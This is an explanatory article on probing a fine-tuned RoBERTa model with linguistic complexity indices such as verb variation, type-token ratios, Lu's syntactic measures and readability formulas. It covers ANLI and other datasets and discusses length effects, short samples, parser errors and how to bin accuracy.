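# Using linguistic complexity indices to probe what a trained language model has learned

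## What the method asks of a trained model

A linguistic complexity index is a number that measures one aspect of the complexity of a text's language, such as the variety of its vocabulary or the length of its sentences. Researchers in second-language learning developed many of these indices to study and grade what learners write. Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP) now use them to study trained models. They compute an index for every test item, check whether the model gets items with high values wrong more often than items with low values, and treat the pattern as evidence of what the model has learned. "Difficulty probe" is a short name for this procedure.

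The founding example comes from Elgaar and Amiri (2023), in *Ling-CL*. They computed verb variation, the number of distinct verbs in a text divided by its total number of verbs, for the validation items of ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a dataset in which the task is to judge how one piece of text bears on another. They then grouped items with similar values into bins and measured how often a language model, RoBERTa-large, was right in each bin. Accuracy fell as verb variation rose.

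From this they conclude that verb variation "can describe the difficulty of ANLI samples to the model", which is a claim about the samples. Their larger aim is to uncover the linguistic knowledge that models learn, and a reader may well want to draw conclusions about that from the plot, such as that RoBERTa never properly learned to follow texts with many different verbs, or that ANLI mostly requires knowledge of verbs. The plot alone doesn't support such conclusions, because passages with varied verbs may also differ in length, topic or the reasoning they require, and any of these could lower accuracy.

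### The model, the data and the task

RoBERTa-large is a neural network with 355 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pretrained it on more than 160 gigabytes of English text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. The network can only predict missing words at this point, so researchers fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples of that task.

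A sample is a single example, which may be a sentence, a pair of sentences or a question. The model learns from the training data, and researchers hold back the validation data to test it on samples it has not seen. Neural networks memorise, so a convoluted training sample can look easy merely because the network has stored its answer. Elgaar and Amiri therefore weigh their indices against results on validation data.

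Accuracy is the share of samples that the model gets right. Loss is the training error on a single sample, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. Suppose a model picks the right label for two samples, with probability 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other. Both count the same towards accuracy, but the losses are about 0.11 and 0.92. If the model had given the right label a probability of only 0.05, the loss would be about 3.0. Loss reflects differences in difficulty that accuracy does not, but a researcher needs the model's probabilities to compute it.

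The founding example uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. One ANLI premise defines melee weapons as those that people use at close quarters, unlike ranged weapons, which strike from a distance. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both close and ranged fighting. The model answered entailment, but the right label is contradiction. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), NLI was for some years a popular test of language understanding because researchers regarded entailment and contradiction as central to meaning.

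Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, set out to make a natural language inference dataset that the models of the day would do badly on. They gave paid annotators a premise and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. The annotators saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the next two. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. The validation set of 3,200 pairs contains only pairs that fooled the model and passed this check, while the training set of 162,865 pairs also includes ones the model got right.

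This history matters for the verb-variation trend because the models that annotators had to fool in the second and third rounds were RoBERTas. When Nie and colleagues trained a fresh RoBERTa on all the data, it scored 73.8% on test pairs from the first round, where the adversary had been an older model called BERT, but only 48.9% and 44.4% on the second and third rounds. Guessing would score 33%. Most of the samples in the original plot were therefore included because they fooled a model of the same kind. A pair with an unusual verb may have been included because of that verb, while a pair with repetitive verbs had to be hard in some other way. One annotator, for example, wrote that somebody "laid waste to" a murdered journalist, and guessed that the model did not recognise the phrase. The slope could easily be different on NLI pairs that were not selected for fooling a model.

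### The other tasks in Ling-CL

Elgaar and Amiri ran their main experiments on the smaller roberta-base with seven datasets, three of them for NLI. The NLI datasets differ greatly in size and source. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) lists 570,000 annotated pairs for SNLI, whose premises come from photo captions, and 2,500 training pairs for RTE. The scores below are for ordinary fine-tuning on each task.

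| Dataset | What the model decides | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI | How a premise bears on a hypothesis, in pairs written to fool a model | 51.4 |
| SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) | The same, with photo captions as premises | 90.4 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.4 |
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.1 |
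| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative sentiment | 94.9 |
| AN-Pairs | Whether an adjective and a noun from a learner's exam go together in their sentence | 71.9 |
| GED (grammatical error detection) | Which words in a sentence are errors | 72.0 |

Most of the scores are accuracies in percent. The CoLA score is a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, and the GED score penalises false alarms more than missed errors.

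A difficulty probe depends on the model making errors. On SST-2 the model is wrong about one time in twenty, so each bin contains few mistakes and a trend is harder to see than on ANLI, where about half the answers are wrong. The indices most strongly associated with loss also vary by task. Those for CoLA differed from those for ANLI and SNLI, and Elgaar and Amiri conclude that no single set of indices can serve as a general difficulty score. A finding about verb variation on ANLI therefore has to be tested again on each new dataset.

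### Where the ingredients come from

Elgaar and Amiri used 241 existing indices. Of these, 56 come from Xiaofei Lu's studies of how people write and speak English as a second language, and the other 185 come from a software library introduced in work on readability. Researchers still use such indices to study people's writing. *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (2026) predicts the proficiency level of people learning Estonian from their texts, using features that include 13 measures of lexical diversity, six of lexical sophistication, and standard readability formulas.

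When researchers apply a complexity index to a learner's writing, the result is evidence about the writer. A learner who uses many different verbs, for example, has shown a wide vocabulary. In a difficulty probe, the model is the reader, and the same index has to measure how hard the text is to understand. That requires a separate assumption, which is doubtful because varied verbs may be hard to produce but quite easy to understand, especially for a network that has already processed 160 gigabytes of prose.

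In a related use, the model does the grading. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) relates 32 linguistic features of student work, together with word count, to the marks language models gave it. Regressions on components of these features accounted for 32% to 37% of the variance in the models' marks, but only 11% of the variance in human marks. This is evidence about what influences a model's judgement, whereas a difficulty probe studies a model's errors and so needs correct answers to compare with the model's.

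The method also draws on research into training curricula, which are schedules that order or weight training samples by difficulty, often with the easy ones first. To build a curriculum, researchers need a difficulty score for every sample. Earlier curricula based this score on sentence length, word rarity or the model's own loss.

To build a richer score, Elgaar and Amiri combined many indices and weighted each by how strongly it was associated with the model's loss on validation samples. *Ling-CL* used this score for curriculum learning (the "CL" in the title), which raised plain accuracy very little: the best variant averaged 75.7 over the seven tasks, against 75.2 without any curriculum. The gain was larger when they grouped test samples by word rarity and counted every group equally. They also reasoned that an index that predicts which samples are hard for a model gives a clue to the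 linguistic knowledge the task requires and to when in training the model learns it. The difficulty probe uses the weights for this purpose, without the curriculum.

### Difficulty probes and probing classifiers

"Probe" already had another meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the older technique. A researcher runs texts through a trained model and records its activations, the numbers that the network's inner layers produce. The researcher then trains a second classifier to predict some linguistic property from those numbers alone. For instance, the original model might classify the sentiment of a review, while the second classifier is trained to predict from its activations which words are nouns and which are verbs. If the second classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about parts of speech.

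For a text *x* with index value *c(x)*, a difficulty probe relates *c(x)* to the model's loss on *x*, or to whether the model's answer *f(x)* equals the right answer *y*. It does not use the model's internal activations, whereas a probing classifier predicts a property *z* from the activations for *x*.

A probing classifier for verb variation would test whether a passage's verb variation can be recovered from RoBERTa's activations. The founding plot shows whether RoBERTa makes more errors when verb variation is high. Either could be true without the other, because a network may encode a property that doesn't affect its answers, and its errors may correlate with a property that can't be recovered from its activations.

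The two techniques therefore have different weaknesses. The main worry in Belinkov's review is that researchers train a probing classifier separately from the original model, so its success does not show that the model uses the information. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task, but probing classifiers could sometimes still recover the property from the activations. A difficulty probe starts from the model's answers, so it tests behaviour directly, but a pattern of right and wrong answers fits many different accounts of what the network is doing.

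*Probing Network Decisions* (2025) falls between the two. It describes a small network that predicts whether a classifier will get a sample right, as the difficulty probe does, but from the classifier's activations. The classifier was more confident on the samples where the network predicted success, which suggests that the activations carry signs of uncertainty. An index is supposed to identify which feature of the text made a sample hard, and the activations do not show this.

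### The steps in order

A full difficulty probe has seven steps.

1. Compute the indices for every sample. An NLI pair has two texts, so Elgaar and Amiri's 241 indices become 482.
2. Sort the samples into bins by the value of one index.
3. Measure accuracy in each bin and read the trend from the lowest bin to the highest.
4. Weigh the indices against one another by how strongly each goes with the model's loss. Many of them overlap, and a trend for one may really belong to another.
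5. Control for confounders, things that vary along with the index and also affect accuracy. In ANLI the round of collection is an obvious candidate: the third round is the hardest, and it adds news, fiction and courtroom speech to the Wikipedia passages of the first two.
6. Intervene. Rewrite a text so that its index value changes while the right answer stays the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.
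7. Interpret what is left of the trend as a statement about the model.

In 2023 Elgaar and Amiri carried out the first four steps and the seventh. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026), they studied a RoBERTa-based model that picks out medical decisions in hospital discharge summaries. They computed seven indices for each passage that human annotators had marked as a decision. Counting only exact matches, the model found 58% of the decisions in passages with the smallest share of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and 24% in those with the largest share. The gap shrank from 34 points to 12 when they also accepted predictions that overlapped sufficiently with the right passage, so much of the trend came from decisions that the model had at least partly found but whose boundaries it had misplaced. This time they also took the fifth step, by checking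 whether the association survived once they allowed for the category of decision.

The procedure is still current, but the results on RoBERTa are out of date. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024, has more than a thousand times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, yet it still scored below 70% on the third round of ANLI. Models have improved a great deal since, so where RoBERTa's accuracy fell in 2023 is no guide to where a present-day model fails, if it fails on such samples at all. A researcher can find out by running the first three steps on any model that returns answers, even if its developer keeps its activations and probabilities private.

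## How a text is turned into complexity scores

Software computes every index from the wording of a sample, without using the model's answer or the correct one. Elgaar and Amiri took 33 vocabulary indices from Lu (2012), a study of stories that learners of English told aloud, and 23 syntax indices from Lu (2010), a study of learners' writing. The other indices come from LingFeat, a readability library that Bruce Lee and colleagues released in 2021. LingFeat also covers vocabulary and syntax, and it adds readability formulas, measures of meaning and measures of the links between sentences.

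The NLI task is to judge how a premise and a hypothesis relate, but none of the 482 scores for a pair is based on comparing the two texts. A hypothesis that repeats half the premise can therefore have the same scores as one that shares no words with it.

The sentences "The dog barked" and "She said he left and said she stayed" show how the indices work and where their results conflict.

### Density, sophistication and variation

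Lexical density is the share of words in a text that are lexical words, meaning nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. These words carry most of the information, so Elgaar and Amiri expect a dense text to be more complex. "The dog barked" has two lexical words out of three, or 0.67. The longer sentence has four out of eight, or 0.50, so it is simpler by this index.

Lexical sophistication is the share of unusual words. One version divides the unusual lexical words by all lexical words, another does the same with types, and verb sophistication divides the unusual verb types by the number of verbs. All three need a list of usual words. *Ling-CL* defines this list as the 2,000 most frequent words of the American National Corpus in one place, and as the 5,000 most frequent words of the dataset or language in another. The choice of list affects which words count as sophisticated. "Skateboarder"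 is rare in general English but common in photo captions, so it could be sophisticated by a general list but not by one drawn from SNLI.

Lexical variation, or lexical diversity, is how varied a text's vocabulary is. If a text has *N* tokens and *T* types, its type-token ratio (TTR) is *T*/*N*. Verb variation is the same ratio for verbs only. "The dog barked" has one verb, so its verb variation is 1/1. The longer sentence has four verbs but three different ones, because "said" occurs twice, so its verb variation is 3/4.

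Researchers have tried to correct this ratio for length by changing the numerator or the denominator. These are the results for verbs:

| Form of verb variation | Formula | "The dog barked" | "She said he left and said she stayed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | T / N | 1 | 0.75 |
| Squared | T² / N | 1 | 2.25 |
| Root | T / √N | 1 | 1.50 |
| Corrected | T / √(2N) | 0.71 | 1.06 |

The plain ratio makes "The dog barked" the more complex sentence, and the other three forms reverse the order. If no verb repeats, *T* equals *N*, so the plain ratio is 1 however many verbs the text has. The squared form then equals *N*, the number of verbs, and the corrected form equals √(*N*/2). In short samples, where verbs seldom repeat, the plain form mostly depends on whether any verb repeats, while the other forms mostly depend on how many verbs there are. *Ling-CL* lists the plain, squared and corrected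 forms as separate indices and uses the plain one in its opening plot. If the squared form had been on the horizontal axis, many samples would have moved from one end of the plot to the other.

The same variants exist for all words together. Kurdi (2020), in *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information*, attributes the root TTR to Guiraud and the corrected TTR to Carroll, and describes both as attempts to remove a bias in the plain ratio. The TTR falls from 1 in the first example sentence to 0.75 in the second, while the root TTR rises from 1.73 to 2.12 and the corrected TTR from 1.22 to 1.50. Elgaar and Amiri also include the log TTR, which is log *T* / log *N*, and the Uber index, which is (log *N*)² / (log *N* − log *T*). The Uber index is undefined for "The dog barked" because no word repeats, which makes the denominator zero.

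Some of these indices are redundant. Corrected TTR is root TTR divided by √2, and squared TTR is root TTR multiplied by itself, so all three rank any set of texts in the same order. Lee and Lee (2023) built a later library, *LFTK*, which derives 220 measures from 65 simple counts, and correlated the measures with the labels of four datasets. As expected, root TTR and corrected TTR had the same correlation with the marks on student essays, 0.696. A list of 241 indices therefore measures far fewer than 241 separate properties of a text, which is one reason Elgaar and Amiri tried cutting it down.

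### Why the type-token ratio falls as a text grows

Each token adds one to *N*, but it adds one to *T* only if the word has not occurred before. The first few words of a text are nearly all new. After that, words like "the", "of" and "said" recur, as do the names of whatever the text is about, so new types appear more and more slowly. TTR will therefore be lower after 500 words than after 50, even if the writer uses the same vocabulary throughout.

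The root TTR overcorrects for text length by dividing the number of types by √*N* instead of *N*, so it tends to rise as a text gets longer. In running text, the number of types commonly grows roughly as *N* to the power *b*, with *b* between one half and one. The TTR then changes as *N* to the power *b* − 1, which shrinks as *N* increases, and the root TTR changes as *N* to the power *b* − ½, which grows.

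Lee and Lee's figures for 1,783 student essays show how badly this can mislead. An essay's mark correlated at 0.83 with its number of different words and at 0.81 with its total number of words, but at −0.45 with its plain TTR. It is more likely that the better writers wrote longer essays, which lowered their ratios, than that they had poorer vocabularies.

The link between a text's total number of words and its share of unique words also appears when a model has to produce text with given index values. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) trained a language model to write to numerical targets for up to 40 indices, including these two. When they added a target for the share of unique words, the model became worse at meeting its target for total words.

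The horizontal axis of the verb-variation plot therefore partly measures length. A long ANLI premise has more verbs and more chances to repeat one, so its verb variation is lower on average. The bins on the right of the plot, where RoBERTa did worse, probably contain a disproportionate number of short passages.

### Measures that try to remove the effect of length

The more careful measures compare texts over a fixed number of words. The simplest is the mean TTR of equal segments. Elgaar and Amiri's list includes it, along with the number of different words in the first *k* tokens and in *k* random tokens. Lu set *k* at 50. The moving-average TTR (MATTR) slides a window of fixed width along the text one word at a time and averages the ratios.

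The D measure, which is also on the list, fits a curve. A program draws random samples of 35 tokens from the text and averages their TTRs, does the same for 36 tokens, and so on up to 50. It then looks for the value of *D* that brings this formula closest to the averages:

TTR = (*D*/*N*) × [√(1 + 2*N*/*D*) − 1]

Here *N* is the size of the random sample. A high *D* means that the TTR falls slowly as the samples grow. HD-D computes nearly the same quantity without drawing random samples. For each type in the text, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that a random sample of 42 tokens contains it at least once. The sum of these probabilities, divided by 42, is the average TTR of such samples.

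*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) as the mean length of the word sequences needed to bring the TTR down to 0.72. A program reads the text and recalculates the TTR after each word. Whenever the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one "factor" and resets the ratio to 1. Any words left over at the end count as a partial factor, in proportion to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. The score is the number of words divided by the number of factors, averaged over a forward and a backward reading.

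In the forward reading of "She said he left and said she stayed", the ratio stays at 1 for the first five words, then drops to 5/6 at the second "said" and to 5/7, or 0.714, at the second "she". That completes one factor, so the score is 8/1 = 8. In the backward reading, the ratio only falls to 6/8 = 0.75, which is 0.89 of a factor, so the score is 8.96. The average is about 8.5. "The dog barked" repeats no words, so it has no factors, and calculating its MTLD would require dividing by zero.

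Studies disagree about which of these measures are unaffected by text length. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, compared several on two collections of texts and found that only MTLD did not vary with length, and that HD-D was a workable substitute for the usual version of D. Elgaar and Amiri describe D as free of bias from sample size. However, Kyle, Eguchi and colleagues, in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, found that neither D nor root TTR was reliable across lengths in the speech of second-language learners. Their results supported tuned versions of MATTR and MTLD, neither of which is among the 33 vocabulary measures that Elgaar and Amiri list.

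*Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2023) reviews more than a century of work on how text length affects lexical diversity indices, and divides the problem into two parts. The first is that an index can depend on the length of the text. In three sets of learners' texts, this dependence disappeared when the index reduced every text to the same length, either by probability, as HD-D does, or by an algorithm. The second is that the results are sensitive to which length is chosen.

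### Minimum lengths, and samples of one sentence

Some of these measures require a minimum text length. HD-D with its usual setting needs 42 tokens and D needs 50, because they are based on samples of up to that many tokens. A text that meets the minimum may still be too short for a stable score. Koizumi (2012) studied short samples of learners' speech and recommended MTLD, for texts of at least 100 tokens. Zenker and Kyle (2021) cut learners' essays to between 50 and 200 words and found that MATTR, HD-D and MTLD were fairly stable from about 50 words. Both figures are for learners of English. Kyle and colleagues point out that much of the earlier testing used longer texts by native speakers.

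Nearly all the samples in a difficulty probe are shorter than that. Elgaar and Amiri report that 75% of the samples in their datasets are single sentences. Even in *Guardian* news articles, sentences average about 21 words, less than half of the more lenient minimum, according to figures in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025).

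Measures meant to compensate for text length don't do so in a sample of 20 words. The number of different words in the first 50 tokens becomes the number of different words in the whole sample. The mean TTR of 50-word segments has no complete segment, so a program must return nothing or use the plain ratio. An MTLD score is extrapolated entirely from the leftover words. Hoang and colleagues, who compared the language of simulated patients with that of people, avoided the problem by joining all of a patient's messages into one text. A difficulty probe can't do this because it needs a separate score for each sample.

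Short samples also allow very few possible scores. With one verb, verb variation can only be 1. With two verbs it is 1/2 or 1, and with three it is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A caption such as "A man on a bike" has no verbs, so its verb variation is 0/0, and whoever writes the software has to decide what to record. Recording 0 would put such captions in the bin for the least varied text, and recording 1 in the bin for the most varied.

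### Clauses and T-units

Lu's syntactic measures count grammatical units and divide one count by another. The most distinctive unit is the T-unit ("minimal terminable unit"), an independent clause plus any clauses that depend on it. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) describes it as the smallest unit that can stand alone as a complete thought. "The dog barked because the cat hissed, and the baby woke" is one sentence with two T-units, because "the baby woke" could stand alone. It has three clauses, one of which ("because the cat hissed") is dependent.

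Of the 23 syntactic measures, nine are plain counts: words, sentences, verb phrases, clauses, T-units, dependent clauses, complex T-units (those with a dependent clause), coordinate phrases and complex nominals, which are noun phrases with modifiers and similar structures. The other 14 are ratios of these counts. *Analyzing Effect of Repeated Reading on Oral Fluency and Narrative Production* (2020) sets out Lu's own grouping of the 14:

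| Group | Measures | The dog, cat and baby sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of unit | Mean length of sentence, T-unit and clause | 11, 5.5 and 3.7 words |
| Sentence complexity | Clauses per sentence | 3 |
| Subordination | Clauses, dependent clauses and complex T-units, each per T-unit; dependent clauses per clause | 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5; 0.33 |
| Coordination | T-units per sentence; coordinate phrases per clause and per T-unit | 2; 0 and 0 |
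| Particular structures | Complex nominals per clause and per T-unit; verb phrases per T-unit | 0 and 0; 1.5 |

These ratios can move in opposite directions for the same change. Elgaar and Amiri contrast "the mouse ate the cheese" with "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased ate the cheese". The second is grammatical, but a reader has to hold two unfinished clauses in mind before reaching a verb. Clauses per T-unit rise from one to three, as expected, but mean clause length falls from 5 words to 3.7, so the second sentence counts as simpler by that measure.

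For single sentences, several of the ratios add no information. Mean sentence length equals the number of words, and clauses per sentence equals the number of clauses. If the sentence is a single T-unit, the ratios per T-unit repeat the same counts.

### Readability formulas

Readability formulas combine a measure of sentence length with a measure of word difficulty. Their authors chose the coefficients by regression, usually against how well people did on comprehension tests. The two best known use the same two ingredients, average words per sentence and average syllables per word. *ReadNet* (2021) gives the Flesch Reading Ease score, in which a higher number means easier text, and Lee and Lee give the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which is meant to correspond to a year of American schooling:

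Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Every word in the two example sentences has one syllable. For "The dog barked" the grade is 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −2.6. For the eight-word sentence it is about −0.7. Their Reading Ease scores are 119 and 114, although people normally read that scale as running from 0 to 100. The negative grades don't correspond to any reading level, because the regression was for passages and these sentences lie outside the range where it is meaningful. The scores can still rank samples, which is enough for a difficulty probe, but the ranking is crude. One extra syllable per word raises the grade as much as 30 extra words per sentence. Replacing a one-syllable word in an eight-word sentence with a three-syllable one raises the grade by almost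 three years.

The formulas also ignore word order. The plain mouse sentence has a grade of −1.8, and the version with the cat and the dog inside it has a grade of 0.5, which is below first grade. The same eleven words in any other order would also have a grade of 0.5.

Other formulas are even less suited to short text. SMOG scales the number of polysyllabic words to a 30-sentence sample, takes the square root, multiplies by 1.043 and adds 3.1291. In a one-sentence text, each polysyllabic word therefore counts as thirty. The SMOG grade is 3.1 with no polysyllabic words, 8.8 with one and 11.2 with two, and no sentence can score in between. The Gunning Fog index adds the average sentence length to the percentage of complex words and multiplies the sum by 0.4, so a single complex word adds four grades to a ten-word caption. Even so, the Fog count of the premise was among the three indices most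 closely associated with the model's loss on SNLI, whose premises are captions.

### Measures of meaning and discourse

LingFeat's semantic measures rely on a topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together. To calculate "semantic richness", LingFeat ranks the topics from most to least probable for the text, multiplies each probability by its rank and adds the results. A text on a single topic scores low, and one that covers many topics scores high. "Semantic noise" measures the shape of the distribution of topic probabilities. Both measures depend on the texts used to build the topic model, and a ten-word caption provides little evidence of its topics.

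Other measures use values looked up for each word in a table. Age-of-acquisition ratings give the age at which people say they learned a word; the set Lee and Lee use covers more than 30,000 English words. SUBTLEX-US gives the frequency of words in American film and television subtitles. These tables work as well for one sentence as for a book, if they contain the words.

Discourse measures concern the links between sentences. Some count named entities, such as people and places. Others come from an "entity grid", which records each entity's role in each sentence (subject, object, something else, or absent) and counts the changes of role from one sentence to the next. Coh-Metrix, an older tool that Kurdi describes, measures the overlap of nouns and other content words between sentences, the frequency of connectives such as "because", and signs of continuity in time and cause.

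The entity grid of a one-sentence text has a single row, so there are no changes of role between sentences to count. Elgaar and Amiri nevertheless list entity-grid transitions among the indices whose importance changed most during training on AN-Pairs, GED, SNLI and SST-2. Three quarters of all samples are single sentences, so these values can come only from the longer samples or from mistakes in dividing the text into sentences.

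### Errors in the counts

A tokenizer divides the text into words, a tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser works out how the words combine. According to *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays* (2016), software obtains Lu's syntactic measures by searching the parser's tree diagrams for patterns that match a clause or a complex nominal. No one checks the counts by hand, so errors in the trees can make the counts wrong.

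A few such errors hardly matter in a long text, but they can change the score of a single sentence substantially. If a tagger mistakes "barked" for a noun, "The dog barked" is scored as having no verbs and no verb variation. If it mistakes "left" for an adjective, the verb variation of the longer sentence drops from 0.75 to 0.67 and its squared form from 2.25 to 1.33. A tagger that labels 97% of words correctly will make at least one error in 22% of eight-word sentences, assuming its errors are independent.

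Some differences between programs' scores come from convention. In "She has left", one common labelling scheme counts two verbs, and another counts one verb and one auxiliary. "Don't" may be one token or two. If a tokenizer counts commas as tokens, every average per word is smaller. A program may also mistake the full stop after "Dr" for the end of a sentence and split a 20-word sentence into two, which lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 3.9. Syllable counters guess from spelling. Lee and Lee warn that even average words per sentence can come out differently in two readability studies. In their own results for two separate datasets, the TTR has the same correlation to three decimals whether or not the program first merges forms like "say" and "said". This is a little suspicious, because merging them should change the number of types.

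Index names are inconsistent too, like the programs. Lu defines noun variation as the number of noun types divided by the number of lexical words, while LFTK divides the number of types in a word class by the number of tokens in that class. Lee and Lee give "squared verb variation" as an example of what LFTK computes, but their full list of 51 variation measures has only simple, root and corrected forms. A study that reports a trend for "noun variation" therefore needs to give the formula, the software and its version.

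Parsing errors that correlate with a task's labels are more dangerous than random ones, because they can create a trend rather than blur one. CoLA's labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical, and developers train most parsers on correct, edited sentences. A parser may therefore give an ungrammatical sentence a strange tree and an unusual number of clauses, and the index then carries some information about the label. Learners' mistakes in GED and AN-Pairs could have the same effect.

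### Do readability formulas match what people find hard?

How well readability formulas match human judgment depends on which human standard is used. The formulas agree moderately well with the levels that teachers and publishers assign to texts. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, computed rank correlations between the formulas and the assigned levels in three English collections and one of Slovenian schoolbooks. A correlation of 1 means that a formula puts the texts in the same order as people did.

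| Measure | Newsela (news, grades 2–12) | OneStopEnglish (news, 3 levels) | WeeBit (ages 7–16) | Slovenian schoolbooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average sentence length | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| SMOG | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Sentence length alone ranks the texts better than any of the formulas in all three English collections, so the word-based part of the formulas made the ranking worse. The high figures for Newsela are partly circular because editors produced its levels by rewriting each article several times, and shortening sentences is one of their main changes, as Thieffry and Martinc point out. OneStopEnglish also consists of rewritten articles, but the correlation there is only 0.60.

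Lee and Lee report a correlation of 0.54 between the Flesch-Kincaid grade and difficulty across 4,724 passages from the CLEAR collection. But an algorithm also produced their difficulty scores, so the correlation mostly measures how closely one formula agrees with another.

Levels also measure reading difficulty only indirectly. In 1948 Rudolf Flesch wrote that data on how easily adults read would be a far better criterion than children's answers to test questions, but that no such data existed. Gruteke Klein and colleagues collected such data by tracking the eyes of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers, who read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles either in the original or in a version that language teachers had simplified. For each paragraph, they compared how much the simplification changed a formula's score with how much it changed people's reading, as measured by the time spent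 on each word, the share of words skipped and the number of backward jumps. Because both versions have the same content, differences of topic largely cancel out.

Most of the 20 readability methods tested, including commercial systems and large language models, predicted the change in reading poorly. Word length and word frequency did as well or better in most comparisons. The best predictor overall was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context. Three measures of memory load, including the depth of embedding in a sentence, also mostly failed, so syntactic indices meant to capture the same load may also do poorly. Most of the formulas looked better when the researchers dropped the control and compared different texts with one another. Part of their apparent success therefore came from what the texts were about, which can also affect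 a difficulty probe because it too compares different texts.

The study covers adults and news, and readability formulas may do worse with other readers or kinds of text. Kurdi's classifier used 118 features, including seven readability formulas, to sort texts for learners of English into levels. Its F-score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.97 on those texts and 0.65 on reading material for children.

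Medical text is especially hard to score because many of its difficult words are short. "He had a stent placed" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of −1.8, while "He had an operation yesterday" has a grade of 10. Abbreviations add to the problem, since a syllable counter that relies on spelling may count "MI" (myocardial infarction, a heart attack) as one syllable. In *Readability Formulas and User Perceptions of Electronic Health Records Difficulty*, Zheng and Yu (2017) asked lay people to rate passages from patients' records and found that the ratings correlated only weakly with the formulas' scores.

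## How accuracy is compared across bins of complexity

A model is either right or wrong on a single sample, so a plot of individual samples against an index would show only two rows of dots. Binning turns the dots into percentages, and the slope of a straight line fitted through them summarises the trend. If the bins have positions *x*ᵢ and accuracies *a*ᵢ, with means *x̄* and *ā*, the least-squares slope is

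slope = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

If the accuracies in bins 1 to 5 are 80, 76, 74, 71 and 69%, the slope is −2.7, so accuracy falls by 2.7 points per bin on average.

Elgaar and Amiri used slopes like this to shorten their list of indices. For each of the 482 scores of a text pair, they measured an ordinarily trained model's accuracy in each bin and fitted a straight line. They kept the 30% of indices with the steepest slopes, which left 144. They do not state how many bins they used, whether they fitted the line against each bin's number or its midpoint, or whether they gave more weight to bins with more samples. The weighting can change which indices are kept, because a bin with very few samples can have almost any accuracy.

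### Where to make the cuts

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of index values. Elgaar and Amiri made theirs with histogram_bin_edges, a function in the Python library NumPy that produces ten equal-width bins by default. Most indices are skewed, so a few extreme values can leave many bins nearly empty. Suppose 999 captions have between 5 and 24 words and one has 65. Six equal-width bins from 5 to 65 are each ten words wide. The first two hold the 999 captions, the next three are empty, and the last holds only the long caption. That one caption determines the width of every bin, and one of the three accuracies that can be computed is based on it alone.

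Equal-count bins, also called quantile bins, each hold the same number of samples. Six bins would hold about 167 captions each, enough for a fair estimate of accuracy. The 65-word caption would share the top bin with captions of perhaps 20 words or more, so the bin would give almost no information about very long captions. Its midpoint would also be misleading, so the mean or median length of its captions would be a better position for the line fit.

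Ties cause problems for equal-count bins. Verb variation, for example, is exactly 1 in most short samples. If 70% of samples have the value 1, three of the four cuts for five equal-count bins (the 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles) are 1. Merging the identical cuts leaves two bins, one with 20% of the samples and one with 80%, and the larger bin mixes samples at 1 with some below it. Keeping five equal bins means splitting samples with identical values at random, so any difference in accuracy between bins that contain only 1s is noise. In their clinical study, Elgaar and Amiri used up to five quantile bins, with fewer where values tied.

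A better solution is to give a common value its own bin. Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, did this for models that find names of people, places and organisations in text. One measure, the share of words in a sentence that never occurred in the training data, was zero for nearly half the test entities, so they put those entities in one bin and divided the rest equally. For the length of a name, they ignored both general rules and made bins for one word, two words, three words, and four or more.

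### Earlier comparisons by bin

Fu and colleagues compared twelve models on six datasets, using eight properties of the names and the sentences around them. For each property, they used a rank correlation to measure how consistently accuracy rose or fell from bin to bin, and a standard deviation to measure how much accuracy varied between bins. Nearly all the models did worse on longer names, with average rank correlations between −0.67 and −0.92.

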